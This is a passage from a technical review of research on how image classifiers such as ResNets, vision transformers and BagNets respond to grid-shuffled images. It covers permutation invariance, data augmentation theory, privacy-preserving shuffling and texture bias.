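For 100 classes, the fall from 47.8% to 29.4% corresponds to a rise in *q* from about 0.7% to 1.2%. With ten classes, the same rise would lower accuracy from 93.5% to 89.5%, a loss of 4 points instead of 18, although shuffling had removed the same amount of evidence. Real classes aren't independent, and CIFAR-100 includes similar ones such as oak, maple and willow trees, so the calculation only illustrates why accuracy falls faster when there are more classes.

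Colour also distinguishes CIFAR-100's classes less well than Imagenette's. With every pixel shuffled, ResNet-50 scored 18.8% on CIFAR-100, far above the 1% expected from guessing, compared with 47.5% on Imagenette. That leaves much more for texture and shape to add on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class, about half as many as Imagenette. To separate these causes, experimenters would have to vary one at a time, for example by shrinking Imagenette's pictures to 32 pixels.

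The loss from shuffling looks plausible only for ResNet-50, because the other two networks' scores on intact images look unreliable. ResNet-101 is listed at 72.1% on intact images, 24 points above ResNet-50, although the two stayed within about 3 points of each other on every transformed version. VOneResNet-50 is listed at 99.7% on intact images but never exceeded 45% on transformed ones. A score of 99.7% would be extraordinary for CIFAR-100 and may be the accuracy on the training images.

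Crowder and Malik were also the only human participants. They enlarged the images to 128 pixels and chose from five possible classes on each trial, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They got every image right with 16-pixel blocks and did better than the networks on everything except flattened images. But they had designed the transformations themselves and used only about five different pictures for each. They acknowledge that they may have remembered some pictures from one condition to the next.

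### Shuffling images to hide them from people

In *Human-imperceptible, Machine-recognizable Images*, Hao, He and colleagues (2023) proposed using the difference between people and networks to protect privacy. Engineers would train a network on shuffled versions of sensitive photographs without seeing what the photographs show. The final version of the paper appeared at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2025.

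Hao and colleagues removed the position embeddings from DeiT-B, a vision transformer, and shuffled the patches of each image. Without position embeddings, the network is invariant to the shuffle by design, because each shuffled block is exactly one patch.

On ImageNet's thousand classes, standard DeiT-B reached 81.8% accuracy on intact images, and the network without position embeddings reached 78.7% on shuffled ones. The 3.1-point loss comes from the missing position information rather than the shuffling, because the network without position embeddings would score the same on intact images. The ResNets in the study by Malik and colleagues, by contrast, had no built-in invariance to block order and had to learn to handle shuffled images.

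They recovered another point, for a total of 79.7%, with what they call a reference-based positional encoding. The network learns one reference vector, subtracts it from the vector of each patch, and passes the difference through two small layers:

*E*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ − *x*_ref).

The network then adds the result back to the patch's vector. Despite its name, this encoding depends only on what a patch contains, so it gives the network no information about where the patch was. The gain must come from the extra processing of each patch, or from chance variation between training runs.

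The paper also gives a score of 4.5% for standard DeiT-B on shuffled patches, probably for a network trained on intact images. A transformer trained on shuffled images could learn to ignore its position embeddings, and the one Qin and colleagues trained only on shuffled images did well even on intact photographs.

Further variations show how little of the original layout the network needs:

| Change to the shuffled images | Accuracy |
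|---|---|
| None (16-pixel patches) | 78.7% |
| 4-pixel gaps between patches | 76.4% |
| 10% of patches removed | 77.1% |
| 8-pixel patches | 73.3% |

The gaps remove the strips along which neighbouring patches would match. Accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so the network can't depend much on fitting edges together. Halving the patch size lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, which may be because a patch has to be large enough to hold useful local features. Hao and colleagues used a hundred times as many classes as Malik and colleagues, but their accuracy fell by only about 3 points with 16-pixel patches. Having many classes therefore isn't enough to make shuffling greatly reduce accuracy, at least for a transformer trained on over a million images.

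#### Object detection

Patch order matters much more in object detection, because the network has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, and it can't place the box correctly without the patches' positions. For this task, Hao and colleagues therefore cut each patch into four smaller squares, averaged the squares pixel by pixel, and kept the averaged patch in its original position instead of shuffling it.

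They tested their detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels and accurate boxes. The largest version fell from 42.0 on intact images to 39.5 on averaged ones, and the smallest from 28.7 to 25.3. These drops show the effect of blurring together the contents of each patch, so they are not evidence that a detector can tolerate a grid shuffle.

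#### How well hidden are the images?

Hao and colleagues claim that people can't recognise the images, but they didn't test this on people. Their evidence is example pictures and attacks by computer programs that try to restore the originals. The earlier experiments with shuffled scenes suggest that recognition would depend on the content, since people could still identify forests from blocks of foliage. A single patch of a private photograph might also show a face or some text.

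One of the attacks used a program that solves jigsaw puzzles by comparing the edges of the pieces. Hao and colleagues point out that 49 pieces have about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders, and that no efficient method is known for solving every such puzzle. But the pieces of a photograph contain many clues about which ones belong together, so a typical photograph may be much easier to reassemble than the worst case. The researchers say that neither shuffling nor averaging alone is secure enough by the standards of cryptography. Using both lowered ImageNet accuracy to 69.5%.

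An earlier privacy project, *Key-Nets* (2020), took a similar approach, adapting VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to face images with shuffled pixels. The network identified about 94% of the faces with light shuffling, which looked like a blur. It identified about 83% with heavier shuffling, although the researchers judged that people could at most tell that the pictures showed faces. *Key-Nets* describes the shuffle as a permutation matrix, a fixed table of where each pixel goes. If every image used the same matrix, the task was easier than it would have been with a new random order for each image.

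### From one distortion to another

Networks can also reach high accuracy on other distortions after training on them. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on twelve distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and several kinds of noise. The images were ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then clicked on one of the classes. They gave 82,880 answers in a laboratory.

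People did better than three standard networks on most of the distortions. The researchers then trained new ResNet-50 networks directly on distorted images, one distortion per network. Each new network did much better than people on the distortion it was trained on, which suggests that the earlier networks failed because of their training, not their design.

The specialists did much worse on distortions they had not been trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other.

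Networks trained on a wider range of images still did poorly on noise they hadn't seen. The researchers trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on the kinds they were trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise gets more than 70%.

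Geirhos and colleagues didn't test grid shuffling, so their result doesn't show that a network trained on one block size would fail on another. Malik and colleagues don't report testing each network on the other block sizes, which would have checked this. Training on shuffled images may well transfer better than training on noisy ones, because an intact image contains all the local features of its shuffled version, whereas noise changes the pixels from which a network computes those features. The success of Qin and colleagues' transformer on intact images also suggests that shuffling transfers better.

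#### What later work found

The failure on new distortions depended partly on the kind of noise used in training. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 with two other kinds of random noise, carefully adjusting their strength. The network improved on many corruptions absent from its training, and matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a standard test with blur, noise, simulated weather and compression. Training against noise chosen to mislead the network improved it further. So data augmentation can generalise to new distortions, although the 2018 experiments show that it doesn't always.

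In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and a wide range of networks, some trained on as many as a billion images. Helped by larger training sets, the best networks were more accurate than people on most of the unusual image sets. They still made different errors from people, although in many cases the errors became more similar as the training set grew.

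These results left open whether networks had become better at handling new distortions or had simply been trained on more kinds of distortion. Blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions for *LAION-C* that are unlikely to occur there. One, called Mosaic, replaces each small tile of a photograph with another picture of similar colour. This is almost the opposite of a grid shuffle, because it keeps the layout but makes the local detail misleading.

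Nineteen people classified distorted images into 16 classes in a laboratory, and the researchers tested 58 vision models on the same distortions. On Mosaic and two other distortions that disrupt edges and texture, the best model did about as well as the best person. On the other three, which cover parts of the object or change the brightness of squares in a grid, the best model did much better than the best person. People still beat every model at the strongest level of one distortion, which breaks the image into bent vertical lines. But they no longer had the general advantage they had in 2018, even on distortions the models had probably never encountered.

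Li and colleagues also trained a large vision transformer further on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. Its accuracy on intact images barely changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%. Unlike the networks of Malik and colleagues, this single network did well on both distorted and intact images. Li and colleagues treat the result as a measure of how much usable information the distortions leave, and suspect that the network relied on features that people don't use.

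They compared the errors of people and models with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*).

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 80% instead, κ is about 0.38. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict.

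κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks on other images. The newer models were more accurate, but they didn't fail on the same pictures as people. Malik and colleagues published only average scores for each condition, so their data can't show whether people and networks failed on the same shuffled photographs.

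## Why does training make a network ignore arrangement?

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for a classifier is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss on an image is 0.105 if that probability is 90% and 0.693 if it is 50%. Whether a network learns to ignore arrangement depends partly on whether using arrangement would lower this loss, and partly on whether the network's design lets it detect arrangement.

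### When every order is equally likely

Suppose that each image has *N* blocks and that the training program shuffles them afresh every time the image comes up. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that this procedure minimises the loss averaged over all the shuffles. Each step changes the weights to suit one randomly shuffled copy, and on average these changes point in the direction that lowers the averaged loss. For an image *x* of class *y*, that loss is

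*L*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*!) Σ_π −log *p*(*y* | π*x*),

where π runs through all *N*! orders and π*x* is the image with its blocks in order π.

A classifier gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If 75% of the images that look a certain way show dogs, the best answer for them is "dog, 75%". For a shuffled image *z*, the best answer is therefore the true probability *P*(*y* | *z*). Let *S* be the set of blocks in *z*, without their order. The shuffle picks every order equally often whatever the class, so *P*(*z* | *S*, *y*) and *P*(*z* | *S*) are both 1/*N*!. Bayes' rule then gives

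*P*(*y* | *z*) = *P*(*z* | *S*, *y*) × *P*(*y* | *S*) / *P*(*z* | *S*) = *P*(*y* | *S*).

The order of the blocks cancels out, so the best classifier depends only on which blocks are present and gives exactly the same probabilities for all *N*! orders.

Averaging leads to the same conclusion. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) proves that averaging any model's output evenly over a group of transformations makes the model invariant to them. A group is a set that contains the inverse of each of its transformations and the combination of any two, and the reorderings of *N* blocks form one. Averaging also never raises the mean loss on randomly shuffled images, because the loss, −log *p*, is a convex function of *p*, the probability given to the correct class. For example, a network that gives the correct class 90% in one order and 50% in another has a mean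 loss of 0.399, while giving it 70% in both reduces the loss to 0.357.

This argument describes the best possible classifier, which a trained network only approximates. Malik and colleagues trained their ResNets on each image 70 times, so the training covered at most 70 of the roughly 10⁸⁹ possible orders of its 64 blocks. The intact image is one of those orders, but it almost never appears in training. A network could therefore respond to intact images quite differently from shuffled ones with almost no increase in its training loss. Training on shuffled images did carry over to intact ones for the transformer of Qin and colleagues, but minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee this by itself.

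### Mixing intact and shuffled images

If the training set includes intact images as well as shuffled ones, the orders are no longer equally likely. Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common in the training set and that half the images are shuffled. Suppose also that fur indicates the right class in 90% of images, while the arrangement of the parts always indicates the right class in intact images and is useless in shuffled ones.

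| Strategy | Intact images | Shuffled images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fur only (invariant) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Use arrangement if there are no seams, otherwise fur | 100% | 90% | 95% |

A network that detects the seams can distinguish intact images from shuffled ones and use the better cue for each. Its average loss is about half that of the invariant network (0.163 against 0.325), so training favours it. The trained network therefore still depends on arrangement in intact images, even though its training set included shuffled ones.

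The seams matter a great deal here because they let the network tell shuffled images from intact ones. Suppose instead that it can't tell them apart, and that the arrangement in a shuffled image points to either class at random. Arrangement is then right 75% of the time over the whole training set. Fur is the stronger cue, so the best policy is to follow fur whenever the two disagree, and accuracy stays at 90%. The network still shouldn't be invariant, because shuffling would change its probabilities but not its answer. If the two cues are otherwise independent, its confidence should be 96% when they agree and 75% when they don't.

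In general, if a share *s* of the training images is shuffled and the blocks alone allow an accuracy of *a*, then an arrangement cue that is perfect on intact images can add at most

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*)

to overall accuracy. With *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9 this is 5 points. It falls to 1 point if 90% of the images are shuffled, and to half a point if fur is right 99% of the time. If the blocks identify the class with certainty, it is zero even when no training image is shuffled. Nothing in the loss then rewards the use of arrangement, although nothing penalises it either, and which features the network ends up using depends on other things, such as which ones it learns first. With ten classes as different as golf balls and churches, *a* is probably high.

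Chen and colleagues describe augmentation as a trade-off between variance and bias. Averaging over transformed copies makes a trained model depend less on which images happened to be in its training set. If the transformed images are as typical of their class as the originals, this adds no bias. A slightly shifted photograph of a cat is still typical, but hardly any natural photograph looks like a shuffled one, so training for invariance to shuffling introduces bias, a systematic error. In the example, the invariant network reaches only 90% accuracy on intact images that a better classifier would get entirely right.

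### Transformers without position embeddings

Some networks, such as vision transformers without position embeddings, ignore patch order whatever their training. If the patch vectors are the rows of a matrix *X*, shuffling the patches reorders the rows and gives *PX*. Here *P* is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its transpose *P*ᵀ reverses the shuffle, so *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix. One layer then processes the shuffled patches as follows.

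1. The network multiplies *X* by three learned matrices to get the queries *Q*, the keys *K* and the values *V*. It treats every row in the same way, so the shuffled input gives *PQ*, *PK* and *PV*.
2. It compares every patch with every other by computing *QK*ᵀ/√*d*, where *d* is the length of each query. After the shuffle this becomes *P*(*QK*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ/√*d*, which contains the same numbers with rows and columns reordered.
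3. The softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1. Each weight depends on the numbers in its row and not on their order, so the weight matrix *A* becomes *PAP*ᵀ.
4. The network multiplies the weights by the values. The result is *PAP*ᵀ*PV* = *PAV*, so every patch receives exactly the vector it would have received before, in a different row.
5. The remaining operations in the layer process each row separately, so they preserve this reordering too.

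The same holds for every later layer. At the end, some transformers average the rows, and an average doesn't depend on order. Others use a class token, an extra vector that stays in place and receives a weighted sum of the patches in each layer. If three patches have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, each keeps its weight when it moves, so the sum is the same. The class scores are therefore identical for every order of the patches.

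Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They measured consistency, the share of images for which the network gives the same answer before and after a shuffle. Without position embeddings, consistency was 100% and accuracy was 77.5%. Including the embeddings raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, to 79.8%.

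#### When blocks and patches don't line up

The proof requires the shuffle to keep each patch intact. A transformer with 16-pixel patches is still invariant to a shuffle of 32-pixel blocks if the two grids line up, because each block then contains four complete patches. Shuffling 8-pixel blocks changes the patch vectors, because each patch then contains four pieces from different parts of the image.

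It is easy to accidentally choose a shuffling grid that doesn't line up with the transformer's 16-pixel patches. An 8 × 8 grid on an image 224 pixels wide has blocks of 28 pixels, which is not a multiple of 16, so the seams cut through 132 of the 196 patches. Most blocks also land at a new offset from the patch grid, so even the uncut patches usually divide a block's contents differently than before. A transformer without position embeddings may tolerate this shuffle, but its design no longer guarantees the same answer.

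### What position embeddings change

A standard vision transformer adds a matrix *R* of position embeddings, one row per location. The intact image enters as *X* + *R* and the shuffled one as *PX* + *R*. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires the embeddings to move with their patches, as *PX* + *PR*. A patch of fur that moves from the centre to a corner gets the corner's embedding, so its vector changes, and so does the result of comparing it with other patches.

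Training on randomly ordered patches can teach a network to disregard position embeddings, because they then carry no information about the class, though the order still affects its output slightly. A network trained on intact images has no such reason to disregard them. When Ren and colleagues shuffled about 15% of the patches among themselves, the standard DeiT-S gave the same answer as on the intact image for 64.3% of images. When they shuffled 27%, its accuracy was 36.0%.

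Ren and colleagues wanted a network that uses position where it is reliable and still works where it isn't. During training, they shuffle some of the patches among themselves and replace those patches' position embeddings with a single shared embedding that means "position unknown". The other patches keep their own embeddings. They also train a small additional network to recover each location's coordinates from its position embedding, which encourages the embeddings to record position clearly.

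| DeiT-S variant | Accuracy on intact images | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| No position embeddings | 77.5% | 100% |
| Some patches shuffled in training | 79.2% | 73.8% |
| Same, with the "unknown" embedding | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Same, with coordinate prediction | 80.5% | 82.9% |

Shuffling alone made the answers more consistent but lowered accuracy slightly. Adding the "unknown" embedding improved both. Like the seams in the example of dogs and cats, this embedding marks the patches whose position means nothing, so the network can use position for the rest. The differences in accuracy are small, and Ren and colleagues don't report how much they vary between training runs.

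The improvement in consistency comes partly from extra help at test time, when the method also marks the shuffled patches as "unknown". On images with 27% of the patches selected, the full method reached 62.9%, while the paper gives 40.6% for the same model without the shared embedding. The paper lists the lower score as a result on intact images, but this may be a mistake, since the other figures in the row match those for shuffled images. If so, most of the network's advantage over the standard DeiT-S came from marking the patches that had moved.

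The method also helped other kinds of networks. ResNet-50 has no position embeddings, so Ren and colleagues could only shuffle the patches. Consistency rose from 51.5% to 69.3%, and accuracy barely changed (79.3% to 79.4%).

### What average pooling discards

A ResNet-50 has no position embeddings to remove, but it does have a step that discards location. For an image 224 pixels wide, its last convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each with 2,048 numbers. Average pooling replaces the 49 vectors with their mean, and the classifier computes its scores from that. Because the final step is linear, the score for a class (leaving out a constant) is

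score(*c*) = (1/49) × [*w_c* · *h*(1) + *w_c* · *h*(2) + … + *w_c* · *h*(49)],

where *h*(*i*) is the vector at location *i* and *w_c* holds the weights for class *c*. Each location in effect casts its own vote, and the network adds up the votes. Rearranging the 49 vectors would leave every score unchanged.

But a grid shuffle rearranges the pixels, not the vectors that get averaged. By the last layer, each vector's receptive field covers a large part of the image, so the vector can encode that an eye lies above a mouth. If one of its 2,048 numbers measures that arrangement, averaging preserves the information but loses the pair's location in the image. Average pooling therefore makes a network invariant to a shuffle only if the earlier layers don't respond to arrangement across blocks, as in networks whose receptive fields are limited to small regions.

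Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much information about shape and texture a network holds before and after pooling. They used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture from its internal activity. Before pooling, these classifiers identified the shape in 66.2% of cases and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. After pooling, accuracy on shape was lower. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller input, since pooling leaves the classifiers with one forty-ninth as many numbers. Still, the network clearly computes more information about shape than it uses to classify images.

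### Random crops and other training choices

Hermann and colleagues also looked for the cause of the preference for texture. When they trained networks to name the shape in images whose shape and texture conflict, the networks learned this about as easily as naming the texture. The architecture evidently doesn't prevent networks from using shape, so the researchers next studied the role of the training images.

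Standard ImageNet training uses random crops. The program cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image, enlarges it to full size, and keeps the original label. If the program picks the area uniformly from this range, 46% of the crops cover less than half the image. A crop of a dog may contain an ear and some fur but no outline, and its label is still "dog". Cropping makes the overall shape a less reliable cue without shuffling the image, while most crops still contain fur.

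To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained four networks twice, once with random crops and once with a fixed centre crop. They then measured shape bias on images whose shape and texture point to different classes. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
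|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered every network's shape bias and raised its accuracy. Engineers choose the training recipe that gives the highest accuracy on ImageNet, and that recipe favours cues that remain after cropping. This helps explain why networks come to depend on local features even though they are never trained on shuffled images.

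Colour distortion, blur and noise had the opposite effect. They make local detail less reliable, and each raised ResNet-50's shape bias. Noise raised it most, to 30.7%. Combining all three, strengthening them and limiting crops to at least 64% of the image raised it to 55.2%, and longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 71.1%. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention changed shape bias little (20.2%, against 23.2% for a matched ResNet-50).

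Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the architecture. They measured which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. They didn't test these networks on grid-shuffled images, so a network with a high shape bias might still classify such images correctly.

### Training a network to match shuffled and intact images

Classification training only concerns the final answer. Misra and van der Maaten (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations*, aimed at the network's representation, the vector of numbers from which later steps compute an answer. Their method, PIRL, learns from images without class labels. Earlier methods of this kind cut each image into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained the network to work out the order. To do that, a network has to preserve information about the shuffle. Misra and van der Maaten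 argue that object recognition needs the reverse, because moving the pieces doesn't change what the image shows. They therefore minimise

average of *D*(*v*(*x*), *v*(π*x*)) over images and shuffles,

where *v* is the representation and *D* is a loss that is low when the two representations are similar.

A network trained only for similarity could succeed by producing the same vector for every image. Moskalev and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in experiments with rotated digits. Penalising changes under one kind of transformation made the network less sensitive to every change in its input, which they think explains its lower accuracy. Misra and van der Maaten avoid the problem by also pushing each image's representation away from those of up to 32,000 other images.

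They trained a ResNet-50 this way, froze it, trained a linear classifier on its representations, and compared the result on ImageNet with results from other training objectives.

| How the ResNet-50 learned | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|
| Predicting the order of the pieces | 45.7% |
| Telling images apart, without the shuffling term | 59.0% |
| PIRL | 63.6% |
| Ordinary training with labels | 75.9% |

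The comparison with order prediction exaggerates the value of invariance, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The second row is the better baseline because it is PIRL without the term for shuffled images. Adding that term gives a gain of 4.6 points. Misra and van der Maaten also measured the distance between the representations of each image and its shuffled pieces. The distances were generally small for PIRL, and much larger and more variable for the network that predicted the order.

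The experiment differs from an ordinary grid shuffle in an important respect. PIRL passes each of the nine pieces through the ResNet separately, then joins the nine resulting vectors in random order and combines them with a further layer. The convolutional layers never process a shuffled picture with its seams. The measured invariance is therefore between a whole image and a collection of separately processed pieces, and the network's response to an actual shuffled photograph could differ. There are also only nine pieces, which have 362,880 possible orders. (The paper gives 9! as about 3.6 million, which is the value of 10!.)

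PIRL's representations also worked well for object detection, which depends on location. After further training on a standard detection task, the network reached an average precision of 54.0, compared with 52.6 for a network first trained with labels in the ordinary way. Evidently, invariance in the final representation doesn't have to remove location information from earlier layers, and further training can make the network use it again.

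### How invariant do trained networks become?

Under ideal conditions, augmentation can produce exact invariance even when the networks' design doesn't require it. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) considers the average prediction of many networks that start from different random weights. If the networks are infinitely wide and train on every transformed copy of every image, transforming an image doesn't change their average class scores. This holds at every stage of training and for any input, including images unlike those in the training set. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width that train on randomly chosen transformations.

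These proofs concern the average over an ensemble, and a single network may still vary. The second proof also requires an architecture compatible with the transformation. An ordinary convolutional network may not be compatible with grid shuffles, because its filters depend on which pixels are neighbours.

Measurements of single networks show partial invariance. *SEIS* (2026) compared networks trained with and without affine augmentation, which shifts, rotates, rescales or slants the images. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised a score for invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41, and a score for how well the network preserves geometric information from about 0.45 to 0.62. Both scores can rise together because a network can store information about the transformation separately from information that the transformation doesn't change. Training on shuffled images might likewise leave information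 about block order inside a network whose answers don't depend on it.

In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) found that augmentation also changes how a network processes unaltered images. They point out that the common description of augmentation, that it makes the altered versions of an image "collapse" onto one representation, covers only the altered images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with different amounts of added noise, and compared how the networks represented 10,000 clean test images. The representations changed in such an orderly way as the noise increased that a simple linear model could estimate how much noise a network had trained on from its response to clean images alone. With weak augmentation, the changes were about as large as those from a different random start,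 and with stronger augmentation they were larger. The study didn't use grid shuffles, but its results suggest that a network trained on shuffled images may also process intact ones differently, even if its accuracy on them is the same.

### Does invariance carry over to new classes?

If a network learned invariance as a general rule, it should apply the rule even to classes for which it had seen few transformed examples. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), using handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. The largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had 5. In one version of the data, the researchers rotated every image by a random angle. In others, they changed the background brightness or the stroke thickness. They then measured how much the network's probabilities changed when they transformed new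 images.

For all three transformations, the networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. Showing the small classes more often helped but didn't close the gap. The pattern was the same when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed versions differed. The cause was therefore mostly the variety of transformations the network had seen for each class.

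Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, report a similar failure. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, but left out the upright images of one digit, for example 5. A convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simpler network all did well on new images of the kinds they had seen. All three did much worse on upright 5s, and training for more than a thousand passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved when the researchers used more angles, which made neighbouring views more alike. Their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, predicts success only if the classes are distinct enough and the transformed versions of each image are similar enough.

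The loss helps explain this result. Every upright digit in the training set belonged to one of the other nine classes, so being upright was perfect evidence against "5", and the best classifier for those data was not invariant. Grid shuffling could cause the same problem if engineers shuffled only the images of dogs, because the seams would then indicate "dog".

Other experiments found better transfer. Hermann and colleagues cite work by Hosseini and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks on normal images and negatives, in which light and dark are reversed. The networks then recognised negatives of a class they had seen only in normal form.

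In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) applied 18 kinds of transformation, such as rotation, blur and changes of hue, to photographs of objects and pasted them onto natural backgrounds. They trained networks on 30 objects, froze the networks, and tested their representations on other objects. In most cases, much of the learned invariance carried over to the new objects. Every training class included the full range of transformations used in training, so a transformation never indicated a class. This may be why their results are more favourable than those of Perin and Deny.

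For a new task, the right invariances often mattered at least as much as the number of training images or the architecture. But representations were less useful when they were invariant to something the task depended on. A network that had learned to ignore block order would presumably have this problem with any task whose classes contain the same parts in different places.

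## What do networks trained on intact images use when the blocks are shuffled?

Naseer and colleagues took networks trained on intact images and tested them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, shuffled on increasingly fine grids. Several sizes of DeiT, a transformer, kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. The paper reports these results only as curves.

The transformers' accuracy peaks when the grid has 196 blocks. These blocks coincide with DeiT's 196 patches, so the shuffle moves the patches without cutting them. Cutting the patches therefore reduces these networks' accuracy, as does changing their order.

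Without position embeddings, the transformer tolerated shuffling better, as the proof for such transformers predicts, and still classified images reasonably well. Naseer and colleagues conclude that position embeddings add only limited information about an image's structure. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the embeddings matter more than that, since shuffling about a quarter of the patches more than halved the accuracy of their standard DeiT-S.

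Naseer and colleagues also trained the smallest DeiT with smaller patches, which made it less accurate on intact images and more sensitive to the choice of grid. A smaller patch contains less of a part such as an eye or a wheel, so the network may have to combine more patches to recognise that part.

### Architecture or training?

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' tolerance to how patches exchange information, which depends on the patches' content. But the same design lost its advantage when they trained DeiT models on stylised photographs, whose textures no longer indicate the class. Shuffling reduced these models' accuracy about as much as it did for a ResNet-50 with the same training, or more.

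Training can also make a convolutional network more tolerant of shuffling. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, on images with patches from other images pasted into them. On finely shuffled images, this network's advantage over the ordinary ConvNeXt grew to more than 20 points, and the network did about as well as Swin, a vision transformer. Pasted patches have straight edges, so the network may have learned to ignore seams.

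Seams alone disrupt ResNet-50, and another experiment suggests that other unfamiliar borders do too. Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 pixels per side and placed it in a corner of a black image. This kept the arrangement within the picture intact, but ResNet-50's accuracy was about 5%, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S.

Burgert and colleagues give figures for three convolutional networks. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept after shuffling.

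| Grid | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 92.1% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 54.8% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.9% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

All three did well with four blocks, but with 64, none kept much more than a third of its accuracy. So tolerance to shuffling varies widely even among convolutional networks, and it usually ends well before the blocks become tiny.

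*RANDOM MASK* (2020) reports a similar decline in accuracy for ResNet-18, a smaller network, from 99.58% with a 2 × 2 grid to 82.66% with 4 × 4 and 17.56% with 8 × 8. ResNet-18 doesn't reach 99% on ordinary ImageNet images, so the test probably used only images that it classified correctly before they were shuffled.

A later comparison, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), found that the VMamba family did best overall on shuffled images, ahead of the transformers and convolutional networks tested. VMamba networks scan the patches in fixed sequences, so a network can evidently tolerate shuffling even when its design makes patch order matter.

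### How far small regions can go

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can use only local features. These networks, called BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50 with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which process one location at a time. This limits the receptive fields to 9, 17 or 33 pixels per side, depending on the version. The score for a class is the average of the evidence from all the regions:

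score(*c*) = (1/*N*) × [*e_c*(*r*₁) + *e_c*(*r*₂) + … + *e_c*(*r_N*)],

where *r*ᵢ is one of the *N* regions and *e_c*(*r*ᵢ) is the evidence for class *c* from that region's pixels alone.

A grid shuffle moves any region that lies within a single block without changing its pixels. The region's evidence stays the same, and so does its contribution to the average. Only regions that cross a block boundary change, so

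new score − old score = (1/*N*) × Σ (new evidence − old evidence),

where the sum includes only those regions. For an image *n* pixels wide, with blocks of *b* pixels and regions of *q* pixels at every position, the share of regions that cross no boundary is

[(*n*/*b*) × (*b* − *q* + 1) / (*n* − *q* + 1)]²

if *q* is no larger than *b*. For an image 224 pixels wide, the following shares do cross a boundary.

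| Block side (pixels) | 9-pixel regions | 17-pixel regions | 33-pixel regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 7% | 15% | 31% |
| 56 | 21% | 41% | 75% |
| 28 | 45% | 79% | 100% |

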